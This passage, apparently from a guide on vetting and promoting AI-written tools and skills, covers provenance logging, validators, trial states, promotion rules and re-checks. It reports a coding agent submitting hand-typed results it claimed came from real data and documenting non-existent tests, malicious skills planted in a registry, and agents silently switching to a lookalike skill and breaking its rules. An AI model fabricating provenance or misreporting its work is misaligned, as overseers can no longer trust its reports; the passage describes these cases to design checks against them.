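Many teams begin with something simpler, a labelled line called a trailer at the end of the commit message, stating that an AI tool helped. The Linux kernel project asked contributors to add a trailer named Assisted-by, with the name of the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed reducing the agent and model to the single word "LLM", arguing that the names advertised proprietary products and conveyed little or no useful information. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, wrote in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026) that developers who test unreleased models may not be free to name them.

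In October, the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the trailer. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the trailer on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10 percent. One maintainer guessed that about 90 percent of contributors now use language models. If 90 percent of changes were also written with AI help, that would include about 89 percent of the changes without a trailer. A reviewer could then infer almost nothing about AI use from a missing trailer.

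The project could not enforce the rule either. As someone pointed out on the kernel mailing list, a contributor can deny having used a model, and nobody can prove otherwise. A more useful suggestion in the same discussion is to state what the model was used for, since that may change how a reviewer approaches the code. The trailer would have been the same whether a contributor used a model to correct the grammar of a comment or to write a memory allocator.

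Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected to dropping the rule without a replacement. He argued that a policy is valuable even if some people ignore it, because it makes the project's expectations clear to contributors. That seems right, but it concerns conduct, and a reviewer still can't treat the trailer as evidence. The project kept the rule that only a person may add the Signed-off-by line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must also review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The project has also put more effort into checking the code itself. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a system that runs several frontier models on each patch.

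The kernel receives code from thousands of people who work on their own machines, so it relies on each of them to remember and honestly report which model they used. A firm that runs its own agents can have its harness automatically log the model and version of every call. The firm still depends on the model provider to report the version correctly, but that is a much smaller risk than relying on each contributor.

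Agent Trace, an open format for recording AI contributions, is more detailed than a trailer. It links ranges of lines in a file to the model and conversation that produced them, so it can distinguish lines written by a person from lines written by different models in the same file. The linked conversation can help explain why a particular line exists. But the coding software supplies the entries, and it cannot detect that a person pasted in code from a chat window. Line numbers also go out of date when someone edits the file with other software. Agent Trace doesn't record tests or approval, so it can fill only the author field of the invoice reader's record.

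Agents can also get provenance wrong when they write it themselves. In auto_research, the coding agent submitted test files containing hand-typed scientific results that it claimed came from real data. It also submitted documentation describing test items that did not exist. The reviewer caught both. This is why the invoice reader's record has a "where the entry comes from" column. If an agent supplied an entry about its own work, someone has to check that entry like any other part of the work.

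### Keeping prompts and sessions

Researchers disagree about how much of the conversation with the agent to keep. Barnes would keep the agents' instruction files, the full transcript and a record of which model was used for each prompt. Because people also edit files by hand, he would add a timestamped "supervision log" of every change to every file, whether a person or a program made it. Later researchers could then search the prompts for misconceptions that led to wrong code, or check whether a different model would arrive at the same result.

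Barba thinks documenting every prompt is unmanageable and a mistake. Much of a long session consists of dead ends and rewording that nobody would write down if they had done it in their head. She would keep the decisions, the reasons for them and the tests in files that the team maintains along with the code. Each entry in her decision record includes the context, the decision, the alternatives and the consequences. For the invented invoice reader, an entry that takes a minute to read might explain that the tool returns an error for 1.240 because it could mean 1240 or 1.24, and that the firm decided against guessing from the supplier's country because some suppliers invoice from several countries.

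A case from auto_research supports keeping more than Barba would. The lead ruled that tests must never generate data, then told the coder to add the test with two made-up tables. Nothing in the gate's report or the reviewer's approval reveals the contradiction, and Zhou could document it only because the log contained the agents' messages to each other. But those messages were short questions and answers between two agents, far less material than a complete transcript.

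Transcripts of coding sessions take far less effort to store than to review. Suppose a session runs to 2 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which is about 1.5 million words, or around 8 megabytes. The sessions for 500 tools would fit on a cheap memory stick, but reading just one at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours. People will instead search the transcripts or have a model summarise them, and the model's summaries will need checking too.

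Privacy is a more serious problem. A transcript contains whatever the agent opened, which for the invoice reader includes suppliers' names, bank details and perhaps an employee's expense claims. The firm may have to delete such data from its accounts after some years, and it could easily forget the copies in the transcripts. A reasonable compromise is to store transcripts separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and to put only their hashes in the permanent record. While a transcript exists, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that it is the original. After it is deleted, the permanent record still contains the brief, the contract, the decisions and the reviewer's objections.

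The code itself has to be stored, because a team may not be able to regenerate it from the transcript. The same prompt may later produce different code, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. Barnes prefers models with public weights because they are more transparent. Anyone can also keep a copy of such a model, but code regenerated with it is still a new tool with a new hash, and the earlier test results and approvals don't apply to it. The transcript can help to explain how a fault got into the code.

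Barba acknowledges a weakness in agent-written decision records. If an agent drafts the test, the commit message and the decision record, a researcher can accept all three without understanding any of them. A recorded decision that nobody made is worse than a gap in the record, because later readers will assume that someone had a reason for it.

### Tracing the numbers in a report

Provenance can also cover what a tool produces. Agents in auto_research that report results can finish a task only by submitting a report, which a program called the validator checks. The validator confirms that every figure file exists and that every cited output still matches its recorded hash. It accepts a number only if the number meets one of three conditions:

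- it appears in the cited output of a tool from the toolkit;
- it appears in the research request that the report cites;
- the report gives its location in a cited paper.

Numbers that an agent saw on a web page, in a file or in the output of a command it typed don't qualify. Nor do numbers from a failed call, a run on made-up data, or any later calculation that used output from either. If the validator rejects a report, the agent gets it back with the reasons.

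The rule is strict in a way that takes some getting used to. If the invented firm applied it and an agent added up two invoice totals itself, the validator would reject the sum, however obviously correct, because the sum appears in no tool's output. The agent would need a tool that adds. In return, the firm could trace every figure in its cash forecast to a particular version of a particular tool and to the invoices that the tool read, because each output also names the earlier outputs used to compute it. (A later step, finding every result that a faulty tool affected, depends on these links.)

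The validator's rule can keep results out of a report. In one run, the toolkit had no working tool for one kind of fit, so an agent computed the two missing quantities with typed commands. The final report listed both as not measured. The agent that combined the results had left them out because the calculation had not subtracted the background signal, but the validator's rule would have excluded them anyway. They would have been the only two numbers in the report that nobody could trace to checked code, though a person in a hurry might still have preferred to have them with a warning.

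Linking a statement to its source is much weaker than this. Zhou cites an evaluation of Kosmos, an AI research system that links each statement in its reports to an analysis notebook or a paper. Independent scientists judged 79.4 percent of 102 such statements accurate, so about one in five was wrong despite its link.

The stricter rule also has three limits, according to Zhou. Provenance establishes only where a number came from, so the validator accepts numbers from a faulty tool that gets through the checks. The reviewer meant to stop faulty tools is itself a language model and can be wrong. The validator confirms that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, but doesn't check that the agent took it from the right place.

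The first limit matters most, as one of Zhou's own analyses illustrates. The pipeline measured 14 properties of the X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole that orbits a star, and all 14 agreed with the published values within the stated uncertainty of three standard deviations. But all ten measurements of how strongly the X-rays were polarised were lower than the published ones. The pipeline reported the offset but did not find its cause, which a companion paper traced to how the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections. All ten numbers had complete provenance, but it took a comparison with other people's results to reveal the offset.

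Invoices can show the third limit too. Suppose the invoice reader's output for a month lists 400 totals, and a report gives one supplier's 980.00 as the amount owed to another. The number is in the cited output, so it passes. Small whole numbers are more likely to pass by mistake, because a figure such as 12 appears in almost any long output. The firm could catch more of these errors by requiring a report to cite the invoice and the field as well as the output. This wouldn't help with numbers from papers, because the validator doesn't compare them with the paper. Zhou left this check out because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable. The location given for such a number is therefore the agent's own claim until somebody looks it up.

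### Tools from public registries

A team can also download tools from public skill registries, but it then usually has no brief, no test log and no way to question the author. Jiang and colleagues report that an organised campaign placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one major marketplace. That figure covers a single campaign and only the skills that someone identified, so it doesn't show what share of skills are malicious. It is still large enough that a registry listing can't be taken as a sign that anyone has checked the tool.

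A signature on such a package identifies the account that published it and shows that the files haven't changed since. This is useful if the team already has a reason to trust the publisher, but if the publisher is a stranger, the team knows only that the stranger's files arrived intact.

A clean security scan is evidence only about the things the scan looks for. In auto_research, the gate's scan for invented data, on its own, stopped six of the eight planted fabrications that contained a banned phrase and none of the six that didn't. Scanners for malicious skills have the same kind of limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 percent of the skills in a registry are malicious and that a scan catches 90 percent of them. About 0.1 percent of the skills that pass will be malicious. If a new kind of malicious skill appears and the scan now catches only half of all malicious skills, the share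 rises to about 0.5 percent. The invented firm's limit for a tool that could cause a loss of $250,000 was 0.37 percent, so its risk could rise above the limit with no change in the scan reports.

Packages that contain written instructions, such as skills, are harder to check than plain code. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare skills with other ways of extending an agent. They conclude that a team can verify a skill only partly before using it, whereas it can check a tool with a fixed interface against its specification. A hash can show whether an instruction file has changed, but an agent may follow the same instructions differently in each session.

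Badhe and colleagues define a rule that lets a skill start only if the current task permits every tool the skill declares. This limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge the publisher. In the invented firm, whose contract allows no network access, an invoice reader downloaded from a registry would not start if it declared network access. Because the publisher writes the declaration, the firm also has to run the skill in an environment that blocks undeclared access.

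The firm can otherwise treat a downloaded tool as a submission from an unknown author. It copies the package into its own library, records the hash and the publisher, writes its own contract, and runs its own gate, held-out tests and review. It gives the publisher's tests the same weight as any author's tests of its own work. The firm should also turn off automatic updates, because the next version will have a different hash and the firm's checks won't cover it.

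## Moving a tool from trial use to trusted use

A tool that has passed its gate, held-out tests and review can go into the library for trial use. Other tasks shouldn't depend on it yet, because nobody has seen how it handles incoming work or how other agents call it.

### The states of a tool

A team can give each version of a tool one of five states, which determines what that version may do. The state applies to an exact file, identified by its hash, so version 3 of the hypothetical invoice reader can stay trusted while version 4 is on trial.

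| State | What the invented invoice reader may do | What changes its state |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Run on copies of old invoices | Passing the gate, held-out tests and review moves it to trial |
| Trial | Read new invoices alongside the clerks, whose figures the firm uses | A clean trial and a named person's approval move it to trusted; a wrong total moves it to quarantine |
| Trusted | Supply totals to the payment scheduler and cash forecast | A suspected fault moves it to quarantine; a better version moves it to retired |
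| Quarantined | Run in isolation for the people investigating it | The investigators either restore its earlier state or retire it |
| Retired | Nothing, though the firm keeps the file and its record | Anyone who wants it back submits it as a new candidate |

Quarantine is useful because people usually suspect a fault before they can prove it. Stopping the invoice reader for a day means clerks type about 20 totals by hand, but each wrong total costs the firm $200.

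Admission and promotion are separate decisions because mistakes in them have very different consequences. If the firm wrongly admits a tool, its staff waste some time on comparisons, whereas if it wrongly promotes one, it pays suppliers the wrong amounts. The promotion decision can also use better evidence, since by then the tool has run on inputs that nobody selected. A single standard for both decisions would be either too strict for trial use or too lenient for payments.

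The astronomy pipeline auto_research builds this separation into its version control. Zhou keeps the tools separate from the checking code, in a repository with two branches (parallel lines of version history). The pipeline commits accepted tools to the working branch but has no access to the trusted branch, so only a person can promote a tool. Each tool is a single commit, so promoting or removing it takes one operation.

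Agents can use a tool in an analysis as soon as it is on the working branch, so its numbers may reach a report before any person has looked at its code. This is reasonable when a scientist will examine the report, but it would be risky for a firm whose payments go out automatically. In four analyses, the pipeline wrote 13 tools and extended four others. Zhou has not yet measured how much work verifying a tool takes a person or how often later analyses reuse one, so it is unclear how well human verification would work with hundreds of tools.

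### Trial use beside the existing method

During the trial, the invoice reader and a clerk each read every new invoice, and the firm acts only on the clerk's total. The clerk shouldn't see the tool's total first, since that would make it easy to copy a mistake. A program compares the two totals, and a second person checks the invoice whenever they differ. If clerks mistype one total in 100 and the tool has the comma fault, a month of 400 invoices will produce about 24 disagreements, 20 caused by the tool and 4 by the clerks.

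The comma fault, which affects 5 percent of invoices, has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 59 checked runs, or about three days of invoices. The firm should still spread the trial over at least a month, because suppliers bill on different dates and the first three days may include no foreign invoices.

A clean trial can greatly reduce the probability that a tool is faulty. In the earlier example, an accepted tool still had an 8.3 percent chance of being faulty. If every remaining fault affected 5 percent of invoices, 59 clean runs would lower this to about 0.4 percent, which is below the limit even for the version that sends payments. However, faults that survive the tests and the review are likely to affect fewer invoices. If they affected one invoice in 200, the same 59 runs would lower the probability only to 6.3 percent. The firm needs about 650 clean results to rule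 out a costly failure rate. These would be hard to assemble for a test, but a trial would collect them in about seven weeks, and the clerks would have typed those totals anyway.

If the author repairs the tool during the trial, the count restarts from zero. The firm also can't ignore a wrong total and wait for a better run, because even a tool with the comma fault will eventually read 59 invoices in a row correctly.

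A tool that sends payments can't run in parallel in the same way, because suppliers would be paid twice. It can instead write its payments to a file, and the firm can compare them with the real ones. This doesn't test how the tool sends payments. It might, for instance, pay twice after a lost connection, so the first real payments should be few and small.

### A rule for promoting revisions

Before a revision replaces a trusted version, the team also needs to know whether it breaks anything that used to work. *FINSKILLOPS* (Ma, Tai and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for this. The paper's system, FinSkillOps, answers questions about the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its skills are written instructions rather than code, such as an instruction to use figures from the fiscal year named in the question.

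When similar errors recur, the system drafts a new skill or revises an old one. It then compares the current set of skills, *Ŝ*, with the set that includes the change, *S′*. It promotes the changed skill, *s′*, only if all three of these conditions hold:

- **Acc_V(*S′*) > Acc_V(*Ŝ*)**. Accuracy rises on *V*, a set of questions with the kind of error that the skill is meant to correct.
- **Reg_P(*S′*, *Ŝ*) = 0**. There are no regressions on *P*, a protected set of questions. Every protected question that the system answered correctly before must still get a correct answer.
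- **FalseTrig(*s′*) = 0**. The skill never activates on a set of test questions outside its scope.

For the invoice reader, *V* could be invoices with decimal commas and *P* could be past invoices that the trusted version read correctly. The out-of-scope cases could be credit notes, for which the tool should return an error.

Over twelve rounds, FinSkillOps proposed 33 changes and promoted six. On a separate set of 200 questions, the number without a fully correct answer fell from 40 to 25. Five candidates failed the protected check, with seven regressions between them. One of the five was a skill for breaking complex questions into steps. It improved the answers it targeted, but it also broke up simple questions and misdirected the search for evidence. A test on the targeted cases alone would have favoured it.

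Ma, Tai and colleagues also tried the system without the protected check. Promoted skills then brought larger gains on the questions they targeted, but caused three regressions. The overall score on the team's own benchmark was 4.32 out of 5 without the check and 4.55 with it. The differences on two public benchmarks were smaller and could be due to chance. The twelve-round results are harder to interpret because the team also changed how the system selected skills and diagnosed errors during those rounds. The team's records of candidates and admission decisions are also incomplete.

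A rule that allows no regressions can reject good changes when answers vary from run to run. If each of 120 protected questions had a 0.5 percent chance of changing from right to wrong at random, a harmless revision would fail 45 percent of the time. The rule suits ordinary code like the invoice reader, which should give the same answer every time, better than it suits a language model.

FinSkillOps also tests before it retires a skill. In the last round, a new skill took over the work of an older one that had stopped activating, and the system retired the older skill after checking that removing it broke no protected case. Partly because of such replacements, the library stayed at four active skills from the fifth round to the twelfth, and their combined text became shorter.

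### How much the checks contribute

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, a system whose skills are small programs that correct an agent's next step. For example, a skill might make the agent search again before it gives a final answer. When HASP accepts a revised skill, it keeps the old version so that researchers can replay earlier runs, but runs only the latest version from then on. The revision therefore goes into full use without first being tried alongside the old version.

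*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retests the skills it has stored. Each skill is a written strategy, which can have a checklist of the actions an agent should visibly take when following it. If an agent satisfies the checklist but fails the task, the checklist may be too lenient. If it succeeds without satisfying the checklist, the checklist may be too strict. Either case can lead the system to propose a revision, which it tests on stored records of earlier tasks. The revised checklist must predict success and failure at least as well as the old one on three measures.

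| System and tasks | Fixed library | Changing library, with the checks | Changing library, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASP, web-search questions | 59.3% correct | 60.3% | 36.3% |
| Skill-V, simulated household tasks | 73.4% completed | 95.3% | 75.0% |

In HASP, adding checked skills raised accuracy by one percentage point, or about six questions in 600, to 60.3 percent, while adding unchecked skills lowered it by 23 points. The checks were therefore valuable mainly because they prevented damage. Accuracy was 48.8 percent when the only check was whether the code ran, and 47.2 percent when the only check was a stronger model's review, so neither check was sufficient alone. However, an appendix describes a lighter procedure for this setting, without the stronger model's review, so it is unclear which checks produced the 60.3 percent.

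Skill-V accepted 46 revisions without its test on earlier tasks and ten with it. Of the 46, nine made at least one of the three measures worse, and only 27 would have met all the acceptance conditions. But the 20-point gap in completed tasks doesn't isolate the value of a cleaner library, because the model was training on its experience with the library at the same time. When Ma, Qian and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and replaced the initial library with the final one, success rose from 89.0 to 95.3 percent. HASP's comparison has the same problem, since its model also trained on runs that used the changing library.

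Skill-V makes new skills available immediately and tests only revisions to existing ones. A variant that added skills but never revised them completed 68.8 percent of tasks, a lower rate than with the fixed library. A new tool that works with accounts needs at least as much checking as a revision to an existing one.

### Choosing among many revisions

Agents can propose 20 revisions in an afternoon, and some of them will look better by luck. Even when a tool always returns the same answer, its score depends on which invoices happen to be in the test. Testing at the 5 percent level means accepting a useless revision one time in twenty. If a team tests 20 useless revisions this way, the probability that it accepts at least one is

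1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of revisions. Each revision then has to pass at the 0.25 percent level, and the probability of accepting any useless one stays below 5 percent. The Šidák correction, which is exact for independent tests, gives almost the same level:

1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.256%.

Zhou's pipeline corrected for repeated testing in this way when it tested for changes in X-ray polarisation. In the most variable of six observations, the probability of seeing that much variation by chance was 0.79 percent. Correcting for six tests raised it to 4.6 percent, and Zhou calls the result marginal.

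The stricter level makes real improvements harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same improvement, a team needs a little over twice as many test cases at the 0.25 percent level as at the 5 percent level. The team also needs an accurate count of the revisions it tried, including those it discarded, so the library software should record every test.

The winner's score will also be too high. Suppose 20 revisions all read 90 percent of invoices correctly, and the firm tests each on a different random sample of 100. The best will typically score about 95 percent. The firm should therefore test the winner again on invoices not used in the selection, and use only that second score.

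An agent that sees a tool's test scores and uses them to design its next revision may gradually fit the tool to the test cases without making it better at new ones. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better validation score isn't enough when an agent keeps changing the set of candidates, and that the range of candidates the agent could reach must also stay limited relative to the amount of data.

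*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) proposes an acceptance rule for systems that modify themselves repeatedly. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data, so the rule requires statistical evidence instead. The framework separates proposing changes from confirming them and spreads the permitted risk of error over the whole series of changes.

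A simple way to spread the risk when nobody knows how many revisions there will be is to test revision number *k* at the level

0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

The first revision has to pass at the 2.5 percent level, the second at 0.83 percent and the twentieth at about 0.012 percent. These levels never add up to more than 5 percent, however many revisions the team tests. But later revisions need very strong evidence, so a team that tests carelessly at the start will find it harder to accept a good revision later.

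Wu and colleagues tested their framework in numerical and synthetic experiments, which measured wrongly accepted changes, retained improvements and the amount of checking required. These experiments don't show how well it would work with a real library of tools. The guarantee also covers only the chosen measure of performance. If no test invoice has a decimal comma, the rule could accept a revision that gets every such invoice wrong.

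### What the approver needs to see

Someone who approves a tool for trusted use should see the results of the checks, the questions they did not resolve and what will depend on the decision. For the invoice reader, the approval request might fit on one page. The entries are invented for this example.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What will use the tool? | The payment scheduler, for about 400 invoices a month |
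| What happened in the trial? | 650 invoices in seven weeks; no wrong totals; 11 errors returned, all on scanned invoices |
| What did nobody test? | Suppliers outside Europe |
| How many attempts did it take? | Passed on the second submission; one earlier version failed its trial |
| What would a fault cost? | About $200 per wrong total |
| What happens if it fails? | Clerks enter the totals again |

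The approver can use the third answer to set a condition, such as sending invoices from outside Europe to a clerk. Trying the tool on a few invoices they choose themselves also helps. In auto_research, each tool's analysis code is separate from the instructions for agents, so a person can run the code directly.

The Linux kernel requires a person to sign off on every contribution, which gives other developers someone to question when a change causes trouble. But the rule doesn't limit how many changes one person may certify, so the quality of each review still depends on how much time that person has.

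A team also has to decide what happens when nobody is available to approve a tool. FinSkillOps was designed to send risky or unclear changes to a financial expert. No expert was available and the review step approved changes by default, so all six promotions relied on automatic checks alone. A tool that handles payments should stay in trial by default until someone can review it.

### Can people keep up?

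*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company with a "2x" mandate for its developers. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. The share merged into the shared code and the share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed about the same. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If these figures describe the same period, people reviewed about 60 percent more pull requests, but the number without human review rose about sixfold.

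One reading is that the company doubled its output without losing quality. Reverts per developer rose less than pull requests per developer (1.4 times against 1.8 times). Reviewers also seem to have scrutinized the AI-written changes they looked at. After the mandate, those changes received about 9 percent more human comments than others and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge. Automated review may have handled the easy cases and left the harder ones to people.

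The rates may also have stayed flat because the checks became more lenient. The study warns that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review is lenient or automated. The revert rate is also limited, because it counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults. Something like the comma fault could also go undetected for months, or a developer might correct it with a new change instead of a revert. The study found that AI-written pull requests were less likely to be reverts, meaning that they were less likely to undo earlier work. This finding does not show how often they were later reverted themselves.

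The published rates can't show which reading is right. A better test would be to closely examine a random sample of merged changes and compare the faults in those that a person had reviewed with the faults in those that nobody had.

Evidence from other projects also suggests that people have limited attention for reviewing code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, both on changes written with AI and on those written without it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. The results in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) were more mixed. Agents' pull requests were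 merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents received more comments. The number of comments is only a rough measure of attention, since good code may need few and a careless reviewer can write many.

A team can protect its approvers' time by promoting fewer tools. If a careful approval takes an hour and the head of accounts can spare two hours a week, the invented firm can promote about 100 tools a year, and its agents could write that many in a day. But a tool needs promotion only when another task will depend on it, and many tools never reach that point. In the office-task experiment by Mak and colleagues, for example, agents never reused 33 of the 75 tools they had stored. Tools that no other task needs yet can stay in trial. Delaying the invoice reader's promotion by a month costs the firm about $200 in lost savings, as much as one wrong total.

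## Re-checking tools after they are accepted

A trusted tool can start to give wrong results without anyone editing it. The invented firm promoted its invoice reader because one version worked with one PDF library, on invoices from one seven-week period, when called by one model. The library, the invoices and the model can all change. Jiang and colleagues warn that correct skills can fail as the services and data formats around them change, and that current systems largely lack ways to detect this in advance.

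### What should start a re-check

Rerunning all of a tool's old tests every week would still miss some problems. For example, tests that use invoices saved last year can't detect that a supplier has since changed its invoice layout. The choice of tests therefore depends on what has changed.

| What changes | What starts the re-check | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's code | Its hash no longer matches the record | The gate, all regression tests, fresh held-out cases and a review |
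| A package it uses | Someone changes the package's version | All regression tests, and old and new versions on the same invoices |
| An outside service | A daily trial call with a known answer fails | The tests that use the service |
| The inputs | A new supplier, or more errors returned than usual | A random sample of recent invoices with checked totals |
| The model or harness that calls it | The version in the call log changes | Saved agent tasks that need the tool |
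| The tools around it | A new caller, or a new tool with a similar description | Tests of the whole chain, and the same saved agent tasks |

Some changes trigger none of these, so the firm should also test a recent sample on a fixed date, perhaps every quarter.

### Pinned versions and outside services

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version that a tool must use, usually in a lockfile, which lists each package with its version and hash. When version 5.3 of the PDF library comes out, the invoice reader keeps using 5.2 until someone edits the lockfile, and that edit starts the tests. The firm can run both versions on last month's 400 invoices and look at every total that differs. But a pinned tool misses security fixes until someone updates the version, and a firm can't pin a service that somebody else runs, such as a bank's payment interface.

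Watching packages and services for changes easily produces false alarms. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a monitor that lists the packages, web addresses and settings mentioned in a skill. A language model then decides which of them the skill relies on. For example, a version number matters in an installation command but not in a comment. Checks without this distinction raised false alarms in 40 percent of the cases where nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases.

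SkillGuard also missed many real changes. It found 76 percent of known changes with the best of five language models, but only 24 percent with the worst. In a scan of 49 real skills, it flagged 12 of the 22 that relied on something that had changed. It also flagged two others, which Fan and colleagues later judged to be out of date. They treat running the skill in a complete working environment as the upper limit of what a monitor could detect. Such a run is often difficult for a long written procedure but easy for a small Python function, so a daily trial call is probably the better check for most generated tools.

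### Which other tools need testing?

A dependency graph records which tools each tool uses. Suppose the invoice reader uses the PDF library and a number converter, and a bank-statement reader uses the same converter. The payment scheduler uses the invoice reader, and the cash forecast uses both readers. When one part changes, the firm retests that part and everything that depends on it, directly or through another tool.

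| What changes | Tools to retest | Tools to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| PDF library | Invoice reader, payment scheduler, cash forecast | Number converter, bank-statement reader |
| Number converter | All five tools | None |
| Invoice reader | Invoice reader, payment scheduler, cash forecast | Number converter, bank-statement reader |
| Payment scheduler | Payment scheduler | The other four |

If the new invoice reader returns exactly the same output as the old one on several hundred saved invoices, running a few invoices through the whole chain is enough to re-check the scheduler and forecast. If the output differs, even because the new reader corrects an error, both need their full tests. The library software should build the dependency graph from logged calls, since an agent may write a script that uses the invoice reader without recording that it does.

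Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, use a dependency graph to estimate risk as well. Each skill has a risk score based on its own record, including failed calls and missing checks on its output. The score then spreads to the skills that use it:

risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it uses.

With α set to 0.5, a payment scheduler with its own risk of 0.1 that uses an invoice reader with a risk of 0.6 would score 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. The firm could then add a check to the scheduler before it failed. The idea is sensible, but it made almost no difference in the experiments (79.5 percent success with this step and 79.0 percent without it), partly because the planning agent didn't yet use the added checks.

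Song and colleagues also deliberately damaged skill libraries by adding duplicates under new names and copies with outdated references, missing checks, missing files, the wrong type of output or too narrow a purpose. A maintenance program then merged, repaired or retired skills by fixed rules, using almost no model calls. Seven agents planned simulated household tasks with the original and the maintained library, and maintenance raised their success rates by 0 to 2.9 points.

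These gains are weak evidence that maintenance repairs damage. They come from the 200-skill library, which contained no damaged skills according to the paper's table of library contents. (The paper's text gives the damaged share as 15 to 90 percent across library sizes, while the table gives 0 to 50 percent.) For the SkillOps agent itself, removing maintenance lowered success by 7.6 points in both the 200-skill library and a 1,000-skill library in which half the skills were damaged. If the benefit came from repairing damage, the loss should have been larger in the damaged library. Success meant only that the planned actions matched a reference sequence, so the experiment didn't test whether the skills gave correct results.

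### A sound tool used for the wrong job

Suppose an agent gives the invoice reader a credit note for 300 euros, which the firm should deduct from its next payment. The tool returns 300, the scheduler pays it, and the supplier ends up with 600 euros too much. The tool's contract excludes credit notes, so the caller made the mistake, and rewriting the number conversion would not fix it.

When a tool returns a wrong result, the firm should first compare the input with the tool's contract. If the contract covers the input, the tool is faulty and every caller is at risk. If it doesn't, the tool may be sound, and the firm needs a clearer description or a check that rejects such inputs. If it is unclear whether the contract covers the input, the firm has to clarify the contract first.

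It is better to make this comparison before each call. A program can confirm that the file is a PDF with selectable text, is under 10 MB and doesn't have "credit note" in its heading. The calling agent has to judge the rest, such as whether its task needs the invoice total or the amount still owed after a part payment. The firm should log refused calls too, because a rise in refusals suggests that the tool's description is misleading agents.

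An agent may also choose a different tool that seems to do the same job. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 312 pairs of similar skills in the coding agent Claude Code with three models. Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original skill by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated one reduced it by 5.9. Task completion didn't fall, but agents' compliance with requirements found only in the original skill fell by 5.6 points. In one run, the agent followed the similar skill and committed its work, which the original skill prohibited. The agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only one of 113 runs in which the similar skill replaced the original.

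The agent usually made this choice early. In 97 percent of the runs that opened the similar skill first, it had not yet changed a file. Yan and colleagues therefore added a program that blocked the first attempt to open the similar skill and directed the agent to the installed one. The agent switched in 96 percent of 179 cases, and these runs then met the installed skill's requirements about as well as runs that had opened it first. Yan and colleagues suggest that platforms store the choice of skill much as a lockfile stores a version. Someone still has to decide which skill is right, as the researchers did before the experiment.

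The problem can get worse as the library grows. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which expanding a library of helpful skills to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points on average, mostly because the model chose the wrong skill or none.

### Tools that work alone but fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found severe interference between skills, but of a kind that ordinary code doesn't have. Each skill was a small block of trained numbers, placed before a language model's input, that made the model perform one operation, such as shifting a row of digits. When the model had to apply two skills in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent. When it applied them in two calls, the second working on the output of the first, the average was between 88.2 and 100 percent.

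When the payment scheduler calls the invoice reader, it receives an explicit result, as in the two-call arrangement, so the low one-call figures can't be used to estimate how often code will fail. The paper presents them as a reason to test libraries of text and code, but doesn't predict what those tests would find. Written instructions loaded into the same prompt are a closer comparison. When the experiment used documents instead of trained blocks, 10 of 29 pairs still interfered on the largest model. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) also studied clashing skill files in one prompt, and found that a merged file worked if it had correct labels and one correct example that followed both skills.

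Code can also fail in combination for more ordinary reasons. Suppose the invoice reader returns totals that already include 20 percent tax, but the scheduler expects totals without tax and adds it again. Each tool passes its own tests, but an invoice for 1,240.50 euros leads to a payment of 1,488.60. One test of the whole chain with a known payment would expose the fault. A library of 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs, so it makes sense to test only the combinations that appear in the call log.

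A block trained beside particular partners worked with them at a median accuracy of 98.0 percent on one model and 95.3 percent on another. With replacement partners that did the same operations, accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent, although every replacement scored at least 90 percent alone. Repairing a pair by training on eight examples left the edited skill with a median accuracy of 23 percent or less on its own task, unless the training included that task. For a library of code, these results suggest testing the callers whenever an equivalent tool replaces an old one, and rerunning a tool's original tests after a repair made for one caller.

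### A new model calling the same tool

The invoice reader's own tests still apply when a new model calls it, but that model may choose another tool, pass a whole folder instead of one file, or ignore an error. The saved agent tasks are meant to catch these mistakes.

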